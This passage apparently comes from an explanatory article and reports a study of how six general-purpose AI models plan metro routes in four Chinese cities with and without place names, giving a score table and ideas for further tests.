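Guo and colleagues instead tested knowledge of connections by asking six general-purpose models for routes in the four Chinese cities, without search or map tools. The models only had to name the stations where the traveller gets on and off each line. The table shows how their scores changed when the researchers removed the place names and left only coordinates. "Near endpoints" is the share of connected routes that start and end within a reasonable distance of the right places, such as 3 kilometres for someone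 on foot.

| Model | Connected | Near endpoints | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.5% → 81.3% | 93.9% → 79.9% | 40.2% → 17.7% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 61.6% → 73.7% | 83.9% → 24.1% | 33.6% → 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.9% → 80.3% | 72.0% → 16.8% | 23.7% → 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 45.0% → 65.5% | 64.2% → 11.3% | 19.8% → 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 60.5% → 78.9% | 60.5% → 14.4% | 18.4% → 0.6% |
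| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% → 64.9% | 50.7% → 15.3% | 15.4% → 0.6% |

Without place names, all six models produced more connected routes, but most of those routes were in the wrong part of the city. Guo and colleagues suggest that the models fell back on well-known stations, which would explain both changes. Only Gemini could still find suitable stations from coordinates in most cases. Newer models have since overtaken all six.

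The scores with place names show that a model can learn a good deal about a transport network from ordinary training text. They don't show whether the model combines separate facts about lines or recalls published directions. General-purpose models are easier to test on this because they accept instructions in words. Researchers could tell a model that a station on a quiet line has closed and ask for the best remaining route. They could choose a closure whose diversion no website is likely to describe.
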